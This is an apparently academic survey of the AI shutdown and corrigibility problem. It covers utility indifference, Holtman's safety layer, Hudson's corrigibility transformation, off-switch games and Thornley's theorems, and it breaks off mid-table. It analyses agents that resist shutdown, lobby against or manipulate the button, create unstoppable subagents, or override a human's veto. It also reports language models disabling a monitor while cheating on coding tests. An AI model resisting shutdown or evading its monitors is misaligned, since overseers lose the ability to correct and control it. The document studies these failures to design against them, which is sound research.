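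Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed interruption in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Carey and Everitt class this approach as a variant of utility indifference for agents that make many decisions in sequence. Hudson (2025) writes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the approach defines a corrigible policy (a rule for choosing actions) rather than a corrigible reward function. The policy is to pursue the original goal unless a shutdown signal arrives, then shut down. Hudson objects that this works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out both the agent itself and the shutdown signals.

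An agent can therefore learn without distortion from interruptions and still not accept shutdown. The delivery robot may value the street correctly and have learned only how to deliver parcels, even though it has been stopped there. But it obeys because of an instruction added to its policy, and its goal gives it no reason to keep that instruction. If it later came to understand its own code, it could see that removing the instruction would lead to more deliveries. It would also have no reason to repair a broken receiver or to make other robots stoppable.

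### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) makes the agent's reward function part of the world the agent models, where accidents, people or the agent itself can change it. In the 2015 model, nothing can alter the utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman argues that this assumption contributes to the conclusion that an indifferent agent will not preserve its shutdown behaviour.

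The running example is a simulated car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 before people press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent can make ten cars in each time step. It can instead make nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. By default, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. Without a correction, the agent lobbies for delay, and at the highest levels of lobbying power people never press the button during the run.

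Holtman's correction takes effect at the moment of the press:

correction = value of continuing normal work from here − value of the best shutdown behaviour from here

With this correction, the agent makes petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric ones at every level of lobbying power shown. The timing of the calculation also solves the coin-toss problem. By the time the arm presses the button, the coin has come up tails and continuing is worth 0, so the compensation is also 0, and the arm is again worth 5.

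The agent still plans as though the button will never be pressed. In one run, it interrupts production at step six to improve the petrol assembly line, but the button is pressed before it can use the improvement. In another, a physical process will disable electric car production at step ten. The agent could prevent this at step three by giving up one car, but it doesn't. After step ten it can make only petrol cars, and since each one now counts as −2, it chooses to make nothing.

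Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever an agent pursuing only the shutdown goal could not achieve a set minimum. The penalty counts before the button is pressed, so the agent has to stay ready for a press that it otherwise ignores in its calculations. It now gives up the one car and builds a second petrol line that it can stop, whereas the earlier version was indifferent between a stoppable line and an unstoppable one.

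Holtman claims that the design meets all five of the 2015 conditions, and adds a sixth, that the agent should maintain the equipment it needs for shutdown. The claim about subagents is the weakest. A subagent that makes only petrol engines escapes the penalty, because the shutdown goal counts only finished cars. Holtman assumes that an advanced agent would normally have an incentive to keep control of its subagents, since it may need to give them other work. This assumption is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

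The proof also requires that the agent's best actions leave its reward function intact, a condition that fails in a sufficiently hostile world. Holtman illustrates this with an imaginary cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its own correction. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a further penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refuses until the offer reaches 5,006. But a very large penalty would lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protection against remote dangers, and would let anyone extort cars by threatening to change its reward function. Disabling the button must also leave the agent worse off. If disabling it slightly increases production as a side effect, the agent may do so.

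Holtman's 2020 follow-up, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes a terminal through which people can change an agent's goals as well as switch it off. The safety layer "partially, and sometimes fully" suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate this process. The revised version of the 2019 paper reports that an agent can provably satisfy all six conditions and still be less corrigible than people would ideally want.

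### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson covers changes of goal as well as shutdown and treats shutdown as a change to the goal of stopping immediately. A goal is corrigible, in Hudson's sense, if the agent's best actions would be the same even if updates sent through the proper channels had no effect on its goal. The method turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one in four steps:

1. Give the agent a new goal that concerns only the reward for its next action, and set that reward equal to the long-run value of the action under the original goal. The agent now chooses the same actions without caring about its own future. It still resists updates, because resistance earns a high reward.
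2. Let the agent reject any update for free. Every action now comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that rejects them. Costly ways of avoiding an update, such as unplugging the off switch, become a waste of effort.
3. Reward both versions by the forecast for the rejecting one. The agent no longer gains by rejecting.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The resulting reward is

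R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with updates rejected) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

where Q is the long-run value, under the original goal, of taking action a in situation s.

As an invented example, suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch subtracts 1 from that value, and people will stop the agent if they can. The bonus is 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
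|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 11 |

The best action is still to do the task, but the agent now accepts the stop instead of refusing it. The agent also has no reason to choose the coin-tossing arm, because it values that arm as if it would reject the resulting shutdown, and the coin would still be fair.

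Hudson claims to meet the first three of the 2015 conditions and the last: the agent shuts down when ordered, does not prevent or cause the order, and otherwise pursues its original goal. An extension covers the remaining condition, on subagents and successors. It gives the agent a free right to reject updates to every agent it creates, and to every agent those create in turn. The updates that corrigible successors might accept then don't make them less useful to the agent than incorrigible ones. Corrigible successors may still take more resources to build, so creating incorrigible ones carries a penalty larger than any possible saving. The agent forecasts the value of its actions as if it would reject all these updates, and again earns the bonus for accepting them.

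The extension assumes that designers know which actions create such agents. Hudson acknowledges that this will need a definition of when one agent has created another, and that an agent facing the penalty would have reason to look for technicalities. The basic theorem also requires that the agent's original goal not include keeping that goal for its own sake. The guarantee that the agent performs as well as before holds only if the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever its goal is, apart from whether an update takes effect. Interfering with the update channel must also have some downside for the agent, since the reward gives it no other reason not to interfere.

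Training has to produce an agent that cares only about its next reward, and has to supply the forecasts. Because the same forecast sets the reward for accepting and for rejecting, the agent prefers to accept even if the forecast is inaccurate. If the agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, it gains nothing by tampering with its own beliefs or goal. Hudson does not prove that training will converge on the intended goal.

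The experiments are small. In one grid world, agents had to cross a tile that sent a legitimate shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of tests in the two settings where the tile was active, and the alternatives did so in less than 10 per cent. In a second grid world, picking fruit under supervision could trigger a change of goal. Agents that could not reject the change had a reason to avoid supervision, and they learned to keep away from supervised fruit. They picked 0.33 pieces on average where fruit was plentiful, while standard agents picked 7.82 and rejected almost every change.

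A later version of the paper adds a test in which three language models could switch off a monitor while cheating on programming problems. Under an ordinary prompt, they switched it off in 33 to 100 per cent of cases. When they were instructed to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to do it, the rate fell to between 0 and 3 per cent. This is weak evidence for the method, since the models were instructed not to disable the monitor and were not trained on the transformed goal.

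Hudson says the transformation meets only one of Carey and Everitt's further requirements, obedience, and suggests writing the others into the original goal. But the agent forecasts the value of its actions as if it will reject every update, so its forecasts would never include a penalty for harm caused by a sudden stop. The goal would instead have to reward being ready to stop at every moment, much as Holtman's extra penalty does.

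| Repair | Failure it removes | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Causal indifference | Pressing the button on bad news; building machines that ignore shutdown | No reason to keep the human informed or make stopping safe; reckless bets against a press |
| Safe interruptibility | Interruptions distorting what the agent learns | Leaves out agents that can reason about themselves and their shutdown signal |
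| Holtman's safety layer | Lobbying over the press; neglect of equipment needed afterwards | Some unstoppable subagents; large enough bribes |
| Carey and Everitt's constraints | Misinformed humans; harmful shutdowns | Requires the human's true utility function |
| Corrigibility transformation | Paying to avoid updates; tampering with its own beliefs | Plans as if no update will take effect; no definition of creating an agent |

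## Deference through uncertainty: the off-switch game

Each repair so far takes the agent's goal as given and changes what it gains or loses when somebody presses the button. Another approach gives the agent a reason to want people to decide whether to switch it off. If an agent is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, the person's attempt to switch it off is evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

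*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a small game between a robot and a human. Stuart Russell, who gave the coffee robot example, is a co-author. The game is an assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility function without knowing exactly what it is.

### Why waiting is never worse

The robot is considering a single action. U is the value of the action to the human, and the robot being off has a value of 0. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

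- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. The human gets U.
- It can switch itself off. The human gets 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches it off, for a value of 0.

Suppose the human always decides correctly, allowing the action if U is positive and switching the robot off if U is negative. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as the robot would get by acting, and at least as much as it would get by switching itself off. What holds for every value of U also holds on average, so

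E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

As an invented example, suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected utility |
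|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting beats acting by 3, because three times in ten the human prevents a loss of 10. So the robot has no reason to disable the switch. It also has no reason to provoke a press, because stopping a good action would lower its payoff by 10.

The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If lightning struck the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the robot would do better to act immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference results of 2015, in which the agent never treats a press as a sign that its goal might be wrong.

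### How human error changes the choice

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting yields

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

Acting still yields 4, so the robot waits only while e is below 0.3. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, this limit is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so it defers only if it expects the human to make fewer mistakes than it would by following its best guess.

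| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 − 10e | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0 |

A robot that is 99 per cent confident will not wait for a human who makes the wrong decision 2 per cent of the time. At that confidence, even a human who never errs raises the expected payoff by only 0.1, so the robot would also act at once if the delay from asking lowered the payoff by more than 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a robot certain of what the human wants waits only if the human never errs.

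The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent confident that the action is worth 10, but thinks it would otherwise be worth −500. Acting yields 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 and waiting yields 9.9 − 14.9e, so the limit on e rises to about 0.34. Even a very confident robot can therefore have good reason to consult a fallible human, provided it knows how bad the rare mistake would be.

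Refusing to wait is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They also model an adult whose mistakes are mostly about unimportant things. The probability that this person lets the action go ahead is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

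where a larger β means more erratic decisions. With β = 5, the person gets a decision worth 10 wrong about 12 per cent of the time and a decision worth 1 wrong about 45 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′, the slope of π, which measures how closely the human's decisions follow U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

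Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not balance deference and usefulness, because a robot with no information about what people want has no basis for choosing an action to propose. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

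Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rework the game so that the robot learns from preferences the human reports. They prove that, if the human's reasoning has cognitive limits, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the human's utility. Standard neural networks do not meet this condition because they output a single best estimate. They also find that the way developers collect preferences can make people appear to make errors. A person who has to choose between two answers they cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot will interpret this as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer.

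### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information might give the robot a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Suppose the robot in the example could disable the switch, study the human's past choices, and then judge the action correctly 99 times in 100. By the earlier formula, this would be worth 7 − 10 × 0.01 = 6.9, while asking a human who errs 5 times in 100 would be worth 6.5. The robot would therefore prefer to study the human and decide alone.

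A robot that stops deferring may do little harm if it has really learned what the human wants. Arbital's *updated deference* sets out the objection from "fully updated deference", which concerns a robot that learns in a flawed way and ends up confident but wrong about what the human wants. Once it has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them, even though they have good reason to stop it.

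*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI whose builders meant it to learn what people want. By mistake, it considers only theories on which people want office supplies. When its programmers rush to switch it off, it concludes that they do not want blue paperclips. Two theories remain, red paperclips and yellow staples, and it finds them equally likely. Guessing between them would achieve 50 per cent of what is possible by its own standard. If it accepts shutdown, people will pursue what they really want. Suppose this achieves 60 per cent by the AI's standard, so that accepting shutdown is better than guessing. But the AI could also resist shutdown, find out which of the two products people prefer, and fill the universe with it, which would achieve 100 per cent.

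An AI that can foresee this will resist before it has learned anything, because shutdown would prevent it from using what it expects to learn. Making the AI believe that observation can't settle its uncertainty doesn't help either. The AI will defer only if it expects people's behaviour to track the correct goal, and if their behaviour does track it, the AI can learn the goal by watching. If its uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour, it has no reason to consult people, and it will eventually average over the possibilities and act as if it had a fixed utility function. The AI would also resist changes to its method of learning, for the same reason that an ordinary agent resists changes to its goal.

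The blog post includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the objection. Russell argued that giving a machine a method for finding out what people value is real progress, just as writing a correct square-root algorithm is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a method is almost certainly simpler than a full description of human preferences, but denied that the method helps with shutdown if it learns the wrong thing. Russell maintained that the AI would still let itself be switched off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

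Those reasons hold only if the human's decisions track the quantity the robot is maximising. A flawed method of learning can break that connection, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. So it matters whether designers can make the AI doubt its own method. Arbital's entry suggests that the AI would need to believe that its reasoning about its goal will go wrong however much evidence it considers, and that people trying to switch it off is a sign of this. Nobody had a formal account of such a belief when Yudkowsky wrote the entry.

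### A programming error that learning cannot correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a case where the flaw is a single sign error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's version, a human recommends an action at each step and an AI system decides whether to follow the recommendation. A safe route is worth 1 to the human. A risky route is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that the system's reward function contains the sign error, which makes it score the −50 outcome as +54.

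A faulty system takes the risky route whatever the human recommends, because it expects a utility of at least 2 from that route. It may understand the human perfectly well and correctly take an order to stop as evidence that the human is in the −50 case, but that is the case in which it expects to gain most. The error and the bad case coincide 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the human's expected utility by 2.5. The remaining 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, so the human would do better not to run the system at all.

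Letting the human issue a shutdown instruction makes no difference if the system is free to weigh it against its other evidence, but it does help if the system is hard-coded to obey. The human recommends the safe route. A sound system takes it, for a utility of 1. A faulty system sets off on the risky route, and the human shuts it down before it does any damage, for a utility of 0. The human's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

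The protection also fails if the faulty system can stop the shutdown instruction from taking effect. Carey tried rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward made even a sound system shut down. A reward equal to what the system would otherwise have received worked only if avoiding the button left the system worse off. The system avoided the button if it could gain slightly by doing so, for example by using the button's hardware for something else.

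Testing a system's model of people would catch only some errors. Carey considers a proposal under which the system follows human orders for a trial period, and keeps following them afterward if it predicts those orders badly. If the system treats a better action and a worse one as the same action, it will appear to predict the human perfectly and pass the test. From then on it will perform the worse action every time, so it will never shut down if shutting down is the better action.

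Carey concludes that an emergency shutdown button should not depend on the whole reward function and prior being right. It should run on a small module whose code people can verify, and the system should have no incentive to remove that module even when other parts of its design are wrong. Carey considers it feasible to describe such a system within CIRL but does not construct one.

### Information the agent does not want or trust

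A robot may also refuse to defer when its reward function contains no error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives two reasons. The first concerns the theorem on which the argument for waiting is modelled. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability.

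Real agents may not meet these conditions. People may want an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent can prefer to avoid evidence because evidence is sometimes misleading. No realistic computer could update by the exact rules, so an actual AI would have to approximate them. Neth argues that if an agent gives any probability to updating incorrectly, then in some situations it maximises expected utility by turning down free information.

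Neth's second reason applies even if Good's conditions hold. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the value of the booking to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first, and booking only if she agrees, has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, provided her answer always reflects what she wants. But Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking.

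With an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, since listening has no downside, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring therefore requires more than valuing information, because Rob must also give up the option of ignoring her answer.

Neth accepts that it can look sensible for Rob to go ahead when a refusal from Alice is more likely to be a slip than a real objection, if Rob started with a reasonable prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned before hearing from her. With a strange prior, the same reasoning can have very bad results. Designers made the robot uncertain to avoid having to specify human preferences correctly, but specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

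People may not be able to correct a robot's bad prior simply by behaving sensibly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot which infers goals from actions cannot become certain of the true goal by observing an action that would be equally sensible under another goal. Suppose an action is the only good choice under the true goal and one of two good choices under a mistaken one. Seeing that action raises the robot's probability for the true goal to two thirds if it started at 0.5, but only to about 0.02 if it started at 0.01.

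Neth's examples do not show how often an AI would refuse to defer, but Neth argues that misleading signals are common and that a single refusal could be disastrous if the action is irreversible. Russell's example of such an action is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

### What each side knows

Even a flawless AI working for a perfectly rational human may avoid shutdown if each knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the original game only so that the human and the AI, who still share a payoff, each see part of the situation.

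In the paper's main example, an AI has code that will delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
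| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the person refuses, which is worth 0. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the person agrees. The average over both versions is 1. The AI and the person do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best they can do, so a perfectly helpful AI bypasses the person whenever it sees legacy code.

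If the AI could report the type of code before the person decided, it could always wait, and the person would run only compatible code, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without any loss, and that an AI which already knows everything the person knows need never defer. Between these extremes, a small improvement in what the person knows can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking if the person knows the full number.

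The AI's behaviour in these examples gives the person the highest expected payoff by definition. Garber and colleagues explain that this behaviour becomes worrying when the payoff leaves out part of what the person cares about, and that most ways of writing payoffs cannot capture complex preferences. The File Deletion Game shows that shared goals do not guarantee deference, but it does not show that an AI with the right goals would do harm by acting alone.

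### What a limited task leaves out

In the off-switch game, U is the full value of the action to the human, including side effects. A task-limited AI usually has a much narrower goal. Suppose a robot's only goal is for a particular car to be pink. The robot is certain that painting the car scores 10 and that stopping scores 0, so a person reaching for the switch gives it no information relevant to its goal. Like the coffee robot, it would rather act at once than risk being stopped.

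The robot has a reason to wait only if its builders make it aim at what the owner wants from the job. It then needs to estimate how likely each way of going against the owner's wishes is, and how bad each mistake would be. For example, the car might belong to a neighbour, or the paint fumes could harm somebody asleep in the garage. In the earlier example, the robot deferred to a person who was wrong up to a third of the time only because it took account of a 1 per cent chance of losing 500. If its model had put that loss at 10, it would have ignored anyone who was wrong more than 1 per cent of the time.

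A bounded task may make deference easier in some ways. A person can probably judge a proposal to paint a car more reliably than a plan to run an economy, and a short job gives the robot less time to gather evidence from other sources. However, a robot may be very confident about a routine job, and a more confident robot tolerates less human error before it stops deferring.

Deference through uncertainty therefore requires a sound model of human preferences, and building one is part of value loading. As with stopping a large job safely, the model need not cover everything people value, but it has to include harms the builders may not have thought of when they described the task.

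## Thornley's three theorems

The off-switch game and most of the repairs to indifference assume an agent that maximises expected utility. The theorems in *The shutdown problem* apply more widely, because Thornley assumes only that an agent has preferences between lotteries and that these preferences meet a few conditions, most of which look harmless. The First Theorem shows that such an agent will act on any preference it has about whether somebody presses its shutdown button. The Second suggests that a useful agent will often have such a preference, and the Third suggests that it will often give something up to satisfy that preference.

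Thornley calls this kind of work constructive decision theory. It concerns how people want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that do, whereas descriptive decision theory concerns how agents actually behave and normative decision theory concerns how rational agents behave. The theorems' conditions therefore also serve as a list of places where a designer might intervene.

### A choice that affects only the button

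Time in the model passes in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. In what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, the agent has three actions:

- **Leave.** The agent leaves the button alone, and people keep full control of it. The probability of a press at the next step is g.
- **Prevent.** The agent tries to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f.
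- **Cause.** The agent tries to bring about a press, which raises the probability to h.

The probabilities are the agent's own estimates, with 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. The agent shuts down immediately if somebody presses the button and keeps running otherwise.

The three actions differ only in how they affect the chance that the button is pressed. Whether or not it is pressed, the chances of a good or bad outcome from then on don't depend on which action the agent took. The coffee robot was in a different situation, because disabling its switch also let the coffee cool. Leaving out such side effects shows what a preference about shutdown does by itself.

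Let "Off" stand for the lottery the agent expects after a press, and "On" for the lottery it expects if nobody presses. With invented probabilities, the agent's choice looks like this:

| Action | Chance of Off | Chance of On |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | f = 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Leave | g = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cause | h = 0.9 | 0.1 |

### From preference to action

The First Theorem has six conditions:

1. **Option Set Independence.** If the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another, it does so whatever other lotteries are available.
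2. **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step, for each action it could take now and each state that could follow. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it.
3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states. It may care whether somebody presses the button, but it does not care whether it tried to influence the press.
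4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one part to the other makes no difference to it.
5. **Transitivity.** If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
6. **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a mixture of the two with more X and less Y to a mixture with less X and more Y.

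An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers On to Off, and Cause if it prefers Off to On. Thornley calls the first kind of agent shutdown-averse and the second shutdown-seeking.

The proof first has to account for the agent's past actions. A trajectory records all of them, so staying on after choosing Prevent is not quite the same outcome as staying on after choosing Leave. The agent does not care about this difference (condition 3), even when the outcomes are lotteries over many such trajectories (condition 4). By Transitivity, an agent that prefers On to Off after one of the actions prefers On to Off after all of them.

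Backward Induction implies that the agent treats its three actions as the three mixtures in the table. Better Chances implies that an agent that prefers On to Off prefers the mixture with the highest probability of On, which is the one for Prevent. Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available action, so the agent always chooses Prevent.

An agent that only slightly prefers to keep running chooses Prevent as reliably as one that would sacrifice almost anything to stay on. It would do so even if Prevent lowered the chance of a press only from 0.5 to 0.499, because the agent gives up nothing by manipulating the button in a shutdown-influencing state. The theorem does not cover an agent without a preference between On and Off. Such an agent might take any of the three actions when manipulation requires no sacrifice, so lacking a preference does not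 guarantee that it leaves the button alone.

### Why useful agents tend to care about shutdown

Designers could try to build an agent with no preference about shutdown in any situation it is likely to meet. The Second Theorem shows that this can rarely succeed if the agent's preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence. Suppose the agent has no preference between lotteries X and Y. If it prefers a third lottery to X, it must also prefer that lottery to Y, and if it prefers X to a third lottery, it must also prefer Y to that lottery. The same holds with X and Y exchanged.

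The proof relies mainly on Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. An agent without a preference between X and Y must therefore be indifferent between them. If it prefers an improved version of X to X, Transitivity implies that it also prefers the improved version to Y.

Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent that discovers facts for people. To be useful, the agent must generally prefer discovering more facts to discovering fewer, at least when it shuts down at the same time either way. If it can run for a short or a long time and discover 0 to 5 facts in either case, there are 6 short trajectories, 6 long ones, and 36 pairs of one short and one long.

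The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. If it were indifferent between one short trajectory and two long ones, it would have to be indifferent between the two long ones, but it prefers the one with more facts. So for each short trajectory, there is at most one long trajectory where the agent is indifferent between the two. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, the agent has a preference about how long it runs.

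A designer can change which trajectories match but cannot get rid of the remaining preferences, as three invented agents show:

| How the agent compares short and long runs | Pairs with no preference | Pairs where it prefers the long run | Pairs where it prefers the short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts only facts | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| It wants one extra fact in return for a long run | 5 | 10 | 21 |
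| It prefers any long run to any short one | 0 | 36 | 0 |

An agent that draws finer distinctions can lack a preference in a smaller share of pairs. If it can discover between 0 and 100 facts, there are 10,201 pairs, and it can lack a preference in at most 101 of them, just under 1 per cent. Thornley identifies this as a trade-off between discrimination and shutdownability. A small task may need fewer distinctions, but an agent that can only succeed or fail at its task still has a preference in at least two of the four pairs.

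Real agents would not have such a tidy ranking. Thornley calls the example "unduly precise" and claims only that an agent with many preferences between trajectories of the same length will also have many between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares the required balance to a knife edge. Unless the agent ranks the short and long trajectories exactly equal, it will resist or seek shutdown, and any small change to either trajectory breaks the tie.

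Thornley has also given a simpler version that starts from a single preference. Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y. Suppose an agent that makes money for its users prefers a long trajectory that earns $2 to a long one that earns $1. Given Completeness, for any short trajectory, the agent must have a preference between it and at least one of the two long ones. John Wentworth makes a similar point in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, which considers an AI meant to follow one goal until somebody presses its button and another afterwards.

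### Giving up results to control the button

Outside a shutdown-influencing state, manipulating the shutdown button usually takes time and other resources that the agent could use for its task. This gives the agent what Thornley calls resource-preserving reasons to leave the button alone. The Third Theorem shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will often have stronger reasons to manipulate it.

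For this theorem, Thornley assumes that a number can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. Under a condition called Pareto Indifference, the agent is indifferent between trajectories that have the same numbers at every step and the same shutdown time. A list of numbers can then stand for a trajectory. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ describes an agent that achieves 6 at the first step, achieves 2 at the second, and shuts down at the third.

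A perfectly patient agent cares how much it achieves but not when, so it is indifferent between ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩. An agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case, it accepts less at an earlier step to get more at a later one. Thornley argues that an agent without even this much patience would be of little use to people. Every action starts a new step, so an agent that looked no further than the next step would appear to be "flailing wildly".

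The formal condition contains two trades. The agent is willing to give up an amount e at an earlier step to gain k times as much later. It is unwilling to take an extra e at the earlier step if this costs it l times as much later. In an invented example, e is 1 and both k and l are 2:

| Trajectory | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 9 | 12 |
| Carry on | 10 | 10 |
| Borrow | 11 | 8 |
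| Stop | 10 | shutdown |

This agent prefers investing to carrying on, and carrying on to borrowing. Completeness requires it to rank stopping somewhere in relation to carrying on, and each possibility has a cost:

- If it ranks carrying on at least as high as stopping, it prefers investing to stopping. It will accept 9 instead of 10 at the first step in return for still running at the second.
- If it ranks stopping at least as high as carrying on, it prefers stopping to borrowing. It will accept 10 instead of 11 at the first step in return for having shut down by the second.

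An agent that is exactly indifferent between stopping and continuing will make both sacrifices. Indifference therefore does not prevent an agent from interfering with the button once the agent can trade present results for future ones.

The sacrifices can be large. Thornley supposes that the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which requires only modest patience. He also supposes that the agent doesn't care about adding a final step with no discoveries, so ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ is as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. The agent then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would give up all 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutting down at the second, and could use the time and energy saved to protect itself from the button.

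More patient agents would give up more. If the agent values each later fact at some fraction of a present one, the largest sacrifice it would make for 101 later facts is:

| Value of a later fact, compared with a present one | Facts it would give up now |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 |
| One half | 50 |
| Equal | 100 |

These figures assume that the sacrifice turns certain shutdown into certain survival. If it only reduces the chance that the button is pressed, an agent that maximises expected utility will sacrifice less. For example, an agent that values later facts at one half and can lower that chance from 0.5 to 0.1 would give up at most 20 facts, since 0.4 × 101 × 0.5 = 20.2. The theorem compares only outcomes that are certain, and Thornley says it "suggests" that agents will spend resources on manipulation.

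Designers could train an impatient agent by giving lower rewards for later results. Thornley considers this promising, but impatience makes the agent less useful, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice to control its shutdown button. The approach works only if people can ensure that manipulating the button would require a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

### Which conditions a designer could drop

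For each condition, Thornley's two questions have these answers:

| Condition | Could a useful agent violate it? | Would that protect the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | Hardly, because it would not think even one step ahead | Perhaps, at the cost of its usefulness |
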